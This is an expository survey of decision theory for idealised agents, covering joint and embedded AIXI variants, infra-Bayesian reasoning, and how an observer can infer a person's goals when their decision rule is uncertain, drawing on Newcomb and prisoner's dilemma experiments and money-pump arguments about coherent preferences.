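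Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI's predictions in perhaps the simplest possible environment, where every percept copies the action before it. They proved that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's mixture fails to learn this rule. The probability it assigns to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero as the run gets longer, whereas the original AIXI's mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive number.

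A mixture of two programs shows how having to predict actions can make an agent worse at predicting percepts. The first program correctly predicts that each percept copies the action, but assigns each action a probability of 0.5. The second assigns each actual action a probability of 0.9 and each correct percept only 0.6. The original AIXI scores programs on percepts alone, so it favors the first, which scores 1 at every step against 0.6 for the second. Joint AIXI scores them on both actions and percepts, so it favors the second, which scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 against 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the first. If the actions are computable, the full mixture also contains a program that predicts both actions and percepts correctly, and joint AIXI will learn to predict the percepts. It therefore fails only on uncomputable action sequences.

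A small change to the mixture, called *normalising*, removes this failure. Some programs stop before they print the next symbol, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalising divides each probability by their total, which turns 0.6 and 0.2 into 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the normalised mixture learns every deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the interaction never ends. The probability it assigns to the correct next percept approaches 1. They doubt that this result extends to environments with chance events, but the question is open.

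Neither theorem describes how joint AIXI would behave. The first assumes that an adversary picks the actions, but joint AIXI would pick its own and might never produce a harmful sequence. Joint AIXI is also harder to compute than its hypotheses, so it has no grain of truth, and nobody has shown whether it learns to act well in ordinary environments.

### One model for the agent and everything else

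A team at Google combined joint prediction with hypotheses that include the agent. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each hypothesis is a *universe*, which generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent updates its beliefs twice in every step. When it takes an action a after a history h, the weight w of a universe λ changes to

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

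Here λ(a | h) is the action's probability under this universe, and ρ(a | h) is the weighted average of that probability over all universes. When the percept arrives, the agent makes the same kind of update using the percept's probability. A standard Bayesian agent updates only on percepts. Updating on actions too lets the agent treat its own actions as evidence about the world.

The agent follows the evidential rule, so every action must have a positive probability. Adding one universe in which everything happens at random ensures this. The agent is uncertain which program it is, so considering an action shifts its beliefs towards the universes in which it takes that action. It therefore avoids supposing that its program returns something other than what it does return.

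**Functional similarity.** An agent can learn about others from its own actions only if it believes that their policies are related to its own. For a universe λ that consists of the agent's policy π and an environment ν (which includes any other agents), the Google team measures this by

S = log₂ [ w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

Suppose an agent thinks that it and the other player are each equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector, and that there is an 80 percent chance they are the same type. The universe with two cooperators then has a weight of 0.4. If the types were independent, the weight would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so S for this universe is log₂(0.4 / 0.25), or about 0.68 bits. If S is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like a separate agent.

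Such similarities are common, because AI systems may run on the same model, organisms share genes, and different agents often find the same solution to a problem. A preference for simple hypotheses also favours them, since a universe with two copies of a program needs only one description of that program. The team proved that every prior of the type AIXI uses links some policies and environments arbitrarily strongly, whatever programming language is used to measure program length. This is an existence proof, so it doesn't establish how strongly such a prior would link two particular AI systems.

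When similarities exist, they can help the agent predict. The upper bound on its total error in a given universe is exactly S lower than the bound for an agent that keeps the two sets of beliefs apart. A smaller bound does not guarantee smaller errors, however, and the team gives examples in which S is large and both agents predict equally well.

**Learning to cooperate with a copy.** The team's main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents who don't know that they are identical. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The agents care only about the current round, so neither has a reason to build a reputation. Each assigns a prior probability α to the other being its exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same pool as its own.

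Both agents begin by defecting, so their moves always match, and every match is evidence that they are copies. They switch to cooperation once the probability of facing a copy exceeds one half. This happens when α > m / (1 + m), where m is the share of the pool that would have defected in every round so far against a defector.

Suppose, for example, that α is 10 percent, that 5 percent of the pool never stops defecting, and that half of the remaining defectors drop out each round. Then m falls from 100 percent to 52.5, 28.8, 16.9 and 10.9 percent. The probability of a copy is about 40 percent after three rounds and just over 50 percent after four, so the agents cooperate from the fifth round on. But if α is below about 4.8 percent, they defect forever, because the permanent defectors remain a good enough explanation of the matching moves. Cooperation therefore depends on a prior probability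 that the theory doesn't fix, although the team argues that simplicity favours a large α.

**Embedded equilibria.** Cooperation between these agents is not a Nash equilibrium, because that concept assumes that one player's move stays fixed when the other's changes. The team defines two alternatives. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, every agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how others resemble it, and those beliefs correctly predict everything that happens. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents also agree on what would happen if one of them acted differently. They infer this from a shared probability distribution over the universes the situation allows, such as those in which two copies always act alike. Cooperation between copies is an equilibrium of both kinds.

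The main theorem states that the agents' play comes as close as one likes to a subjective embedded equilibrium within a finite time, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. It assumes that:

- every agent gives the true universe, including itself, a positive prior probability;
- every agent gives every possible action a positive probability;
- every agent computes the best plan for an unlimited future;
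- all agents see each other's actions and know their own payoffs.

If the agents also share exactly the same mixture of universes, their play approaches an embedded equilibrium. If they have private observations and must learn what rewards their actions bring, the theorem still holds for a weaker equilibrium that allows correlated private information.

In that more realistic setting, the result guarantees very little. The team proved that for any environment and any combination of deterministic policies, some set of beliefs makes those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. This is again because an agent can keep false beliefs about actions it never takes, such as the belief that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous. Learning from its own actions can make this worse, because the agent may treat an unusual action of its own as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Deliberate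 exploration could correct such beliefs, but it can also destroy the agent.

The realistic setting also makes embedded and separate agents harder to distinguish. A separate agent could believe that its environment copies whatever it does, and with the right prior it would start cooperating with its twin just as the embedded agent does. This belief would be false, since the agent's move doesn't cause the other player's, but no observation would ever contradict it. The team favors the embedded version because "the other player is like me" is a natural hypothesis that plausibly deserves a high prior, while "my moves cause the other player's" would have to be added by hand.

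To satisfy the first assumption, the agents can use a reflective oracle or a new device that the team calls a *reflective universal inductor*. The inductor's oracle answers questions about the agent's own mixture of hypotheses, such as whether it gives the next bit a probability above p, rather than questions about arbitrary programs. Each hypothesis is a universe that may consult the oracle, so the predictions the oracle is asked about can depend on its own answers. The team proved that a consistent oracle of this type exists.

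The inductor handles programs that never produce an output more sensibly than a reflective oracle does. The oracle may assign their missing probability to either output, whereas the inductor leaves it unassigned. But with the inductor, all agents must have the same prior, and they can ask only a limited number of questions per action. That limit rules out perfect planning over an unlimited future, so the convergence result applies to agents that plan further ahead and more accurately over time.

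### Reasoning with sets of probability distributions

An agent without a grain of truth may still know something true about the world. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, builds beliefs from such partial knowledge. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent doesn't say how likely each member is. Uncertainty without probabilities is known as *Knightian uncertainty*. The agent values each policy by its worst expected result over the set, and chooses the policy π for which this is highest:

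V(π) = min over P in the set of E_P[U | π]

Suppose the walker from the earlier example knows only that the chance of a spare umbrella is between 5 and 50 percent. Taking an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the chance. Leaving it at home is worth 0.6 × 0.05 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.15 in the worst case, so the walker takes it. If the true chance is 30 percent, this is the right decision, which the Bayesian walker got wrong. If the true chance were 50 percent, taking the umbrella would be worth 0.5 a day less than leaving it. A walker who knew that the chance was at least 40 percent would leave the umbrella, because doing so would be worth 5.2 even in the worst case.

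The truth still has to be in the set, but this is a much weaker condition than a grain of truth. The range from 5 to 50 percent contains a sister with a 30 percent habit even though the walker never thought of that number. A hypothesis can also leave most of the world unspecified. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) uses models that predict the result of one recommended action and place no limits on what follows any other action. A set wide enough to be safe may lead to overly cautious choices. The theory does not supply a good set, so the designer has to choose one or the agent has to learn it.

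Updating such beliefs needs care. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black and yellow in unknown proportions. An agent can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow", and wins 1 if the bet is right. Someone draws a ball and reveals that it isn't yellow, and the agent may then switch bets. The table gives the worst-case value of each bet.

| | Before the draw | After "not yellow", ordinary updating | After "not yellow", infra-Bayesian updating |
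|---|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Ordinary updating applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. There may be no black balls at all, so the worst case for black is now 0, and the agent abandons its first choice, although both bets would have won on yellow. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps a record of what a bet would have earned in the cases that the observation ruled out. With b black balls, "black or yellow" has b/90 from black plus a recorded (60 − b)/90 from yellow, which is 2/3 for every b. The agent therefore sticks to the plan it preferred before the draw, much as an updateless agent does. (The full rule also rescales the values, which doesn't change their order.)

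*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. The agent represents its beliefs as sets, and each element is a weighted probability distribution plus a constant that stores the value from ruled-out cases. It can mix hypotheses with weights, as a Bayesian does, or pool them without weights and plan for the worst case. If every set contains a single distribution and all mixtures have weights, it becomes an ordinary Bayesian agent. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case *regret* (the reward it missed compared with the best policy) than classical learning agents. It also found the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem.

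These experiments covered problems with finitely many outcomes in which one decision doesn't change the situation for the next. Theory has gone somewhat further. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies an agent that chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs follow a set of distributions instead of a single one. It proves limits on the agent's regret in many natural cases. The paper leaves open when an algorithm with low regret can run efficiently.

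### What remains uncomputable

Uncomputable agents differ in how closely a computer can approximate them. Something is *limit-computable* if a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually converges on the right answer, even if nobody can tell how close the current guess is. AIXI with an unlimited future is not limit-computable, but a version that accepts a small loss of reward is. Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracles are also limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that reflective AIXI, which can reason about its equals, has an algorithm that one can stop at any time for its best answer so far. Nobody has shown this for the original AIXI, so in this sense the reflective version is easier to approximate.

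The Google team's agents are uncomputable too, and their hypotheses include uncomputable universes. The agents also have to share one oracle, whose answers come from a joint solution for all the agents, so their predictions of each other are consistent before they have met. The team would like to remove the shared oracle, because real agents have to reach consistent expectations by watching each other.

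Like these agents, many current AI models predict both observations and their own actions. But they learn by adjusting a network on batches of data, and a network small enough to run will probably have no grain of truth in a world full of other networks. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves open whether its predictions would then become slightly worse or fail altogether. It also does not explain how an agent could safely rewrite its own decision procedure or goals.

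## Inferring goals when the decision rule is uncertain

An observer who infers a goal from a choice has to assume some decision rule, and the same choice can suggest different goals under different rules. For example, the walker's sister correctly predicts nine times in ten whether the walker will pack an umbrella, and she leaves a spare in the car when she expects the walker not to. An observer who knows this sees the walker set out without an umbrella. With β = 1 and even odds at the start, the observer should be 35 percent confident that the walker hates rain if the walker reasons causally, and 51 percent confident if the walker reasons evidentially. The first figure is lower because a causal walker who hates rain would usually have packed an umbrella. An evidential walker who hates rain would rely on the sister, so leaving without an umbrella is almost no evidence either way.

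### The one-boxer who seems to dislike money

A 2018 forum post, *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning*, describes a hypothetical learner that watches people face Newcomb's problem and keeps every reward function that rates the chosen action above the alternative. If the learner reasons causally, it treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed, so it sees one-boxers as giving up $1,000. It correctly infers that two-boxers like money, but it also infers that one-boxers prefer to have less money, when they actually want more.

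We can calculate the size of the error by assuming noisy rationality. Suppose the observer starts with even odds on two goals, liking money (each $1,000 is worth 1 unit) and disliking it (each $1,000 is worth −1), with β = 1 and a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time. For a causal reasoner who likes money, taking the extra $1,000 is better by 1 unit, so the probability of leaving it behind is 1 / (1 + e), or about 0.27. For an evidential reasoner who likes money, taking one box is better by $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000, or 979 units, so this reasoner is practically certain to take one box.

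| Probability of taking one box | Likes money | Dislikes money |
|---|---|---|
| Causal rule | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Evidential rule | almost 1 | almost 0 |

After seeing someone take one box, an observer who is sure of the causal rule gives a probability of 0.27 to "likes money". An observer who is sure of the evidential rule gives it a probability of nearly 1. Now suppose the observer thinks the rule is evidential with probability q. Someone who likes money then takes one box with probability q + 0.27(1 − q), and someone who dislikes it does so with probability 0.73(1 − q). These add up to 1, so Bayes' rule gives

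P(likes money | one box) = 0.27 + 0.73q

which passes one half when q is about 0.32.

However, no value of q solves the problem. The same calculation for someone who takes both boxes gives 0.73(1 − q), which falls below one half at the same point. The observer therefore thinks that one-boxers probably dislike money if q is below 0.32, and thinks this of two-boxers if q is above it. Seeing the choice also leaves q unchanged, because one-boxing has probability one half under each rule when averaged over the two goals. The observer needs separate evidence about the goal.

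The post considers several repairs and raises doubts about all of them. One-boxers earn more in the long run, but the learner is comparing taking the second box with leaving it, not one-boxers with two-boxers. The learner could instead study the decision to become a one-boxer, but then it would in effect be assuming functional decision theory, and would misread everyone who doesn't use it. It could look at how the person privately evaluates the options, but those evaluations are close to what it is trying to infer. Simple choices without predictors would avoid the difficulty but may not reveal everything people value.

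Averaging over many situations is more promising, and the post acknowledges that it works if problems like Newcomb's don't dominate. Suppose an observer wrongly assumes the causal rule in the example above. The observer multiplies the odds that the person likes money by e each time the person takes $1,000 instead of nothing, and divides them by e each time the person one-boxes. The observer therefore gets the goal wrong only if the person one-boxes more often than they make the ordinary choice. The remaining fix is to learn the person's decision rule as well, which the post describes as a hard problem in itself.

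The list of available actions matters too. If the person could also walk away with nothing, someone who disliked money would do that, so the learner can discard the reversed goal. According to the post, "maximise money" still doesn't fit, because a causal reasoner with that goal would take both boxes. An observer that allows for noise in the person's choices does better. If the person thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, taking it is worth 500 units more than walking away to someone who likes money, and 500 units less to someone who dislikes it. The observer becomes practically certain that the person likes money, but may wrongly infer another goal to explain why they left the $1,000. For example, a distaste for seeming greedy that is worth 2 units would raise the predicted chance of one-boxing from 0.27 to 0.73.

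A reply to the post argues that this is an ordinary misspecified inference, which can happen without a predictor. For example, a learner that doesn't know people underestimate how long their work will take may conclude that they enjoy missing deadlines. The reply is right about the structure of the error, but the decision rule differs from an ordinary bias because theorists disagree about what the unbiased choice would be. Oesterheld (2018) ran into this problem in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, which uses Bayes' rule to assign utility functions to physical objects. The calculation requires the probability that a roughly rational agent with a given goal would make the observed choice, and the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory leaves that probability open.

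### Kindness or correlation

Many people have cooperated with a stranger when defecting would have benefited them more, whereas few have faced Newcomb's problem. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish evidential player cooperates if the probability that both players make the same move exceeds 5/7, and a causal player cooperates if they care enough about the other person. Let w be the weight the causal player puts on the other's payoff, where 0 is complete selfishness and 1 is equal concern.

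| Value to the player | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + w |

Cooperating with a cooperator is better than defecting if 3 + 3w > 5, which means w > 2/3. Cooperating with a defector is better if 5w > 1 + w, which means w > 1/4. A causal player with a weight above 2/3 therefore cooperates whatever they expect the other to do, and one with a weight below 1/4 always defects. A player with a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 cooperates only if they think the other is likely enough to defect, because the player gives up 1 and the other gains 4 when the other defects, whereas the player gives up 2 and the other gains 3 when the other cooperates.

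A causal player with w = 0.8 who thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect prefers cooperating by 1.3 units. So does a selfish evidential player who expects the other's move to match its own nine times in ten. With β = 1, each cooperates with probability 0.79, so an observer who watched either of them play a hundred strangers could not tell which one it was.

The observer can tell the two explanations apart by letting a fair coin choose the partner's move while a real person still collects the partner's payoff. The coin removes the correlation between the two moves, but cooperating still benefits someone else. The evidential player now expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, and cooperates with probability 0.18. For the altruist, cooperating is worth 1.5 + 4w = 4.7 and defecting is worth 3 + 0.5w = 3.4. The difference is still 1.3, so the altruist's probability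 of cooperating doesn't change. If the two explanations began at even odds, one act of cooperation with a coin-set partner raises the probability of altruism to 81 percent, and one defection raises the probability of selfish evidential reasoning to 79 percent.

Revealing the partner's move also removes the correlation for an evidential player. The forum post *Cooperation without kindness or strategy* asks what someone should do on learning that their perfect clone has already cooperated. A player with purely instrumental reasons defects and gets 5, while a player who counts the clone's payoff as fully their own cooperates, because the combined payoff is 3 + 3 rather than 5 + 0. But an updateless player may also cooperate and so could be mistaken for an altruist. If such a player chose a policy before knowing which copy would move first, cooperating in both positions would bring 3 on average,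 while exploiting the first mover would bring (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. The coin avoids this confusion because the player's policy can't affect it.

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, found that many participants defected when they knew that the other player had defected, and also when they knew that the other had cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know. Apart from noise, a causal player with a fixed weight w can't behave this way, because if defecting is better in both columns of the table, it is better on any average of the two. A selfish evidential player would show this pattern, because learning the other's move takes away the reason to cooperate. Shafir and Tversky instead attribute it to a failure to think through each possibility in turn, and the pattern alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

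Other experiments remove the human counterpart instead of the correlation. *Social Preferences and Cooperation in Simple Social Dilemma Games*, by Cox, Karam and Murphy, compared one-shot games with and without a human counterpart. Cooperation was slightly lower when there was nobody to benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant. That counts against altruism as the main cause, though habit or confusion could explain the remaining cooperation just as well as evidential reasoning does.

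Changing the payoffs is less informative, because both explanations predict that cooperation will rise with the reward for mutual cooperation. In the example above, increasing that reward from 3 to 4 lowers the required chance of a match from 5/7 to 5/8, and the required weight on the other player's payoff from 2/3 to 1/4. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) reports an experiment with four games that differed only in this reward, in which cooperation rose with the reward from 23 to 60 percent.

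### What people do when something predicts them

Newcomb's problem should be a cleaner test, because an experimenter can safely assume that participants like money and then infer their decision rule from their choices. The results vary widely. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* gathers the older surveys. After Martin Gardner discussed the problem in Scientific American, 652 readers sent in their choices, and 74 percent favoured one box. In a 1979 experiment by MacCrimmon and Larson, 17 of 19 participants favoured one box. Shafir and Tversky made the predictor a computer program that used a database, so that participants wouldn't think their choice could influence the past, and 65 percent of 40 participants still took one box. According to *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, the polls with the largest samples come closest to an even split.

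*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* adds two experiments built around an imaginary game show. The host offers the contestant $1,000, and a machine with a perfect record over two million predictions has already transferred $1 million to the contestant's account if it predicted that the contestant would refuse. In the first experiment, 85 percent of 99 participants refused the $1,000, which corresponds to taking one box. In the second, only 34 percent of 92 did. The second version stated that the machine had collected its information before the show, used participants from a different website, and included two extra comprehension questions that drew attention to what happens when the machine is wrong. According to the paper, these questions probably caused most of the difference. Both experiments excluded about 70 percent of the people who took part, mostly through attention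 and comprehension checks, so the percentages describe an unusually careful minority.

Those who took the $1,000 did not resemble textbook causal theorists either. Such a theorist takes the money, but if they later forgot the show, they would be delighted to learn that they had refused it, because that would indicate they had won a million dollars. Of the 61 people who took the money in the second experiment, 56 said they would prefer to learn that they had taken it. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that few of his one-boxing students reasoned evidentially either. Many agreed that their argument also supports taking one box when both boxes are transparent, where the evidential rule recommends taking both. They were thinking about the benefits of being committed to one box, which is closer to choosing a policy.

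*AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 participants in total. Most of the studies used real money. One box held a guaranteed $1 and the other held $3 or nothing, depending on a prediction that participants believed an AI had made, though no algorithm was predicting anything. In the largest study, with 601 people, 45 percent took only the uncertain box after only reading about the AI and 42 percent after chatting with it, compared with 15 percent when a random generator determined the contents. The AI label clearly changed people's choices, but it is less clear that it did so through evidential reasoning.

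An evidential reasoner who thinks the AI is right with probability p should take one box when 3p > 1 + 3(1 − p), which requires p to be above 2/3. Participants put the AI's accuracy at 62 or 63 percent on average, just below that threshold, and those who took one box did not give significantly higher estimates than those who took both. Naito and Shirado therefore fitted a model in which a person treats their action as linked to the prediction with probability q, and as independent of it otherwise. They estimated q at 0.68 for the AI (95 percent interval 0.43 to 0.93) and 0.44 for the random generator (0.08 to 0.84), so the data hardly distinguish the two. On a score where lower is better, their mixed model got 713, a purely evidential one 716 and a purely causal one 729. A model without any decision theory, which gave the AI and random groups their own rates of one-boxing, would score about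 670. The AI label affected people's choices in some way that none of the theories captured.

The same effect would mislead an observer in ordinary life. In one of Naito and Shirado's scenarios, a job applicant hears that a company has already decided whether to make an offer, based on a forecast of whether the applicant will interview elsewhere. The applicant can now accept or decline an interview with an equally attractive rival. Across this and two similar scenarios, people gave up the extra opportunity in 27 percent of cases when an AI made the forecast, 37 percent when a human expert did, and 11 percent when nobody did. An observer who assumed that applicants reason causally would conclude that those who declined were not interested in the rival.

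### Acting to get good news

Psychologists have run an experiment much like the smoking lesion and infected kitten-lover thought experiments. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercising. Between the two trials, they told some that people who tolerate the cold better after exercise tend to live longer, and told others the reverse. On the second trial, tolerance shifted in the direction each group had been told went with a long life. The supposed cause of the link was an inborn heart condition, which holding an arm in cold water can't change.

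This looks like evidential reasoning, but a causal reasoner with a particular goal might do the same. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, suggest that people value both the results of an action and what the action reveals about themselves:

V(x) = u(x, θ₀) + λ Σ v(θ) · P(θ | x)

Here x is the action, such as the number of seconds spent in the water, and θ is a trait that people can't observe in themselves, such as sensitivity to cold, with θ₀ as its true value. The function v(θ) measures how pleasant it would be to discover that one's trait is θ, and λ is the weight of that pleasure. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec warn against confusing this rule with evidential decision theory, whose formula doesn't contain θ₀. For an observer, it matters more that enduring the cold really causes relief. A person can want that relief, so λ can be part of their goal and the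 rule can still be causal.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also measured what people will pay for good news. They asked 85 Princeton students to classify 100 Korean characters as more "male" or more "female", with 2 cents for each answer that matched the majority opinion of an earlier group. In a second round, the students had to guess the gender of each character before seeing it, and then classify it again. Changing a classification to agree with the guess couldn't make the guess more accurate, and it tended to lose money. When a $40 bonus went to the best guessers, students changed their original classification to agree with the guess in 23.4 percent of trials, and changed it to disagree in only 8.6 percent. When the bonus rewarded accurate classification instead, the figures were 18.3 and 11.7 percent. So the students favoured their guesses more when agreement was better news about their chance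 of winning the bonus.

Moderate self-deceivers became more confident after confirming a guess, but the most extreme ones did not. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that the extreme students partly saw through their own answers, and kept confirming because admitting another wrong guess would have ended their hopes of the bonus. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) argue in *Self-deception requires vagueness* that people behave this way only when the setting is vague enough for them to view their own action as something they merely observe. If so, the people in the cold-water study were not following the evidential rule consistently, and would abandon it once they saw clearly that they were choosing the result.

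Another explanation is a mistaken belief about causes, as Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment illustrates. They asked 315 undergraduates to imagine an election. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of anonymous course notes, describes two parties with 4 million supporters each, plus 4 million independents. Some students read that the independents would decide the result, and others that it would depend on which party's supporters turned out. One vote had the same causal impact in both cases, but more students said they would vote when turnout among people like them was decisive. According to the notes, these students were also more likely to think that their own decision would affect other supporters. Someone who believes that is reasoning causally from a false premise. The experiment also recorded only what students said they would do in an invented country.

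### Inferring the rule and the goal together

An observer who doesn't know the rule can treat it as a second unknown. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) provides a model for this, since it uses Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences, beliefs and biases jointly from a sequence of actions. If U is a candidate goal and D a candidate decision rule, the probability of the pair after n choices is proportional to

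P(U) · P(D) · P(a₁ | U, D) · … · P(aₙ | U, D)

assuming that the goal and rule are independent at the outset. Each factor P(a | U, D) comes from the noisy-choice formula, with expected utilities calculated by rule D. Adding up the results over all the rules gives the probability of each goal.

The order in which the observer collects evidence doesn't affect this product, but the kinds of choice do. A practical procedure has five steps:

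1. List the candidate goals and rules. The goals should include concern for others and a wish for reassurance, and the rules should include choosing a policy, because Schwarz's students did something like that.
2. Find out what the person believes about the situation, including how accurate the predictor is and whether the choice can influence the prediction. Naito and Shirado asked about accuracy before revealing the outcome, so that winning or losing could not colour the answer.
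3. Use choices on which all the rules agree to estimate the goal and the amount of noise. In Naito and Shirado's random condition, 15 percent of people gave up a certain dollar for nothing, which corresponds to a β of about 1.7 per dollar if they all liked money.
4. Use choices on which the rules disagree to estimate the rule. A coin-set partner separates altruism from reliance on correlation, and transparent boxes separate the evidential rule from policy choice.
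5. Check whether the best pair predicts new choices better than a simple record of past frequencies. If it doesn't, the true rule or goal is probably missing from the list.

The one-boxer shows why the third step matters. Suppose the observer starts with even odds on both the goal and the rule, and first sees the person take $1,000 instead of nothing on five ordinary occasions. The probability that the person likes money rises to 99.3 percent, and the rule stays at even odds. When the person then takes one box, the probability of the evidential rule rises to 79 percent, and the probability of liking money rises slightly, to 99.6 percent. After three one-boxings, the observer is 98 percent sure of the evidential rule. Without the ordinary choices, one-boxing would have left the rule at even odds, and an observer who assumed the causal rule would have taken it as evidence that the person dislikes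 money.

But the observer's list of rules has to include the one the person uses. If someone who likes money can see a million dollars in one box, they would leave the $1,000 in the other with a probability of only 0.27 under either the causal or the evidential rule. An observer who considers only those two rules will therefore treat every such refusal as evidence that the person doesn't like money, even when they do. Including policy choice in the list avoids this error.

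The observer also shouldn't assume that a person always uses the same rule. The two game-show experiments recruited different people, but the size of the shift between them suggests that wording influences how people approach the problem. The observer can allow for this by assigning the rule a separate probability in each type of situation, as in Naito and Shirado's model, but this requires more data. The choices must also be ones that the person would make unobserved.

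All of this relies on a short list of plausible decision rules. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who knows nothing about how rational a person is cannot determine the person's goal, even with complete knowledge of the person's behaviour in every environment.

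## Allowing for false beliefs and inconsistent choices

To infer goals from imperfect choices, an observer needs to account for systematic errors as well as random ones. People repeatedly plan to save money and then spend it, or avoid a safe street because they think it is dangerous. The observer can model the causes of these errors, such as temptation and false beliefs, alongside the goal.

### What makes choices coherent

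Choices are coherent in the standard sense if some utility function fits all of them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one does exactly when the agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms. (A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome.) The forum essay *There are no coherence theorems* sets them out:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
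- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the alternative is the same in both cases.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates a failure of transitivity with an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. The academic prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. A dean who charges $20 for each change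 of contract can therefore take the academic through three changes and back to the first offer, at a loss of $60.

No utility function fits these preferences, because each post would need a higher utility than the next, and the last would need a higher utility than the first. An observer who assumed noisy rationality would fit the choices best by giving all three posts the same utility. The observer would then give each option in a pair a probability of one half, although the academic always chooses the same one.

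An academic who knew the dean's plan could avoid the loss by stopping early. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to end the matter for a small fee, with the academic keeping the full professorship. If the academic refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and after another refusal, the assistant post. The academic can reason backwards from the last offer:

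1. At the last offer, the academic would take the assistant post over the full professorship.
2. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate post and the assistant post, and the academic would take the associate post.
3. The first offer is therefore a choice between the associate post and the full professorship minus the fee, and the academic pays the fee.

Refusing all three offers would have kept the full professorship for free. Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free, and concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational. He doesn't claim that such deans are common, or that cyclic preferences do much harm in practice.

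### The dispute over completeness

The argument is weaker for agents that can't compare some options. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann's remark that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. *There are no coherence theorems* gives the example of someone who must choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still prefer neither, they have a *preferential gap*, which violates completeness.

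AI safety researchers have often claimed that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility because theorems show that any other agent is open to exploitation. The essay argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but it doesn't involve exploitation. The Complete Class Theorem does concern strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes completeness and transitivity, which are two of those axioms. Only money-pump arguments derive the axioms from the threat of exploitation, and they need further assumptions.

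Suppose the owner of the egg can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against a preference, so the owner might make both and lose a dollar, but doesn't have to. The essay proposes never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. An owner who follows this policy keeps the album after the first swap and never has to act against a preference.

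Gustafsson would object that the egg is a sunk cost once it is gone, so only the options still available should matter. He thinks the mistake is the first swap, which risks a loss without offering anything the owner prefers, and his argument for completeness relies on a requirement to avoid such risks. The dispute therefore depends on whether options that are no longer available may influence a choice. An updateless agent, which follows the policy that was best in advance, routinely lets them. *There are no coherence theorems* adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. His argument against cycles doesn't. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump.

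*Why Not Subagents?* defends the opposite conclusion with a different argument, that an agent with gaps in its preferences misses possible gains. In its example, John and David share a pizza and change the topping only if both prefer the new one. John values mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1, while David values them at 1, 2 and 3. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either.

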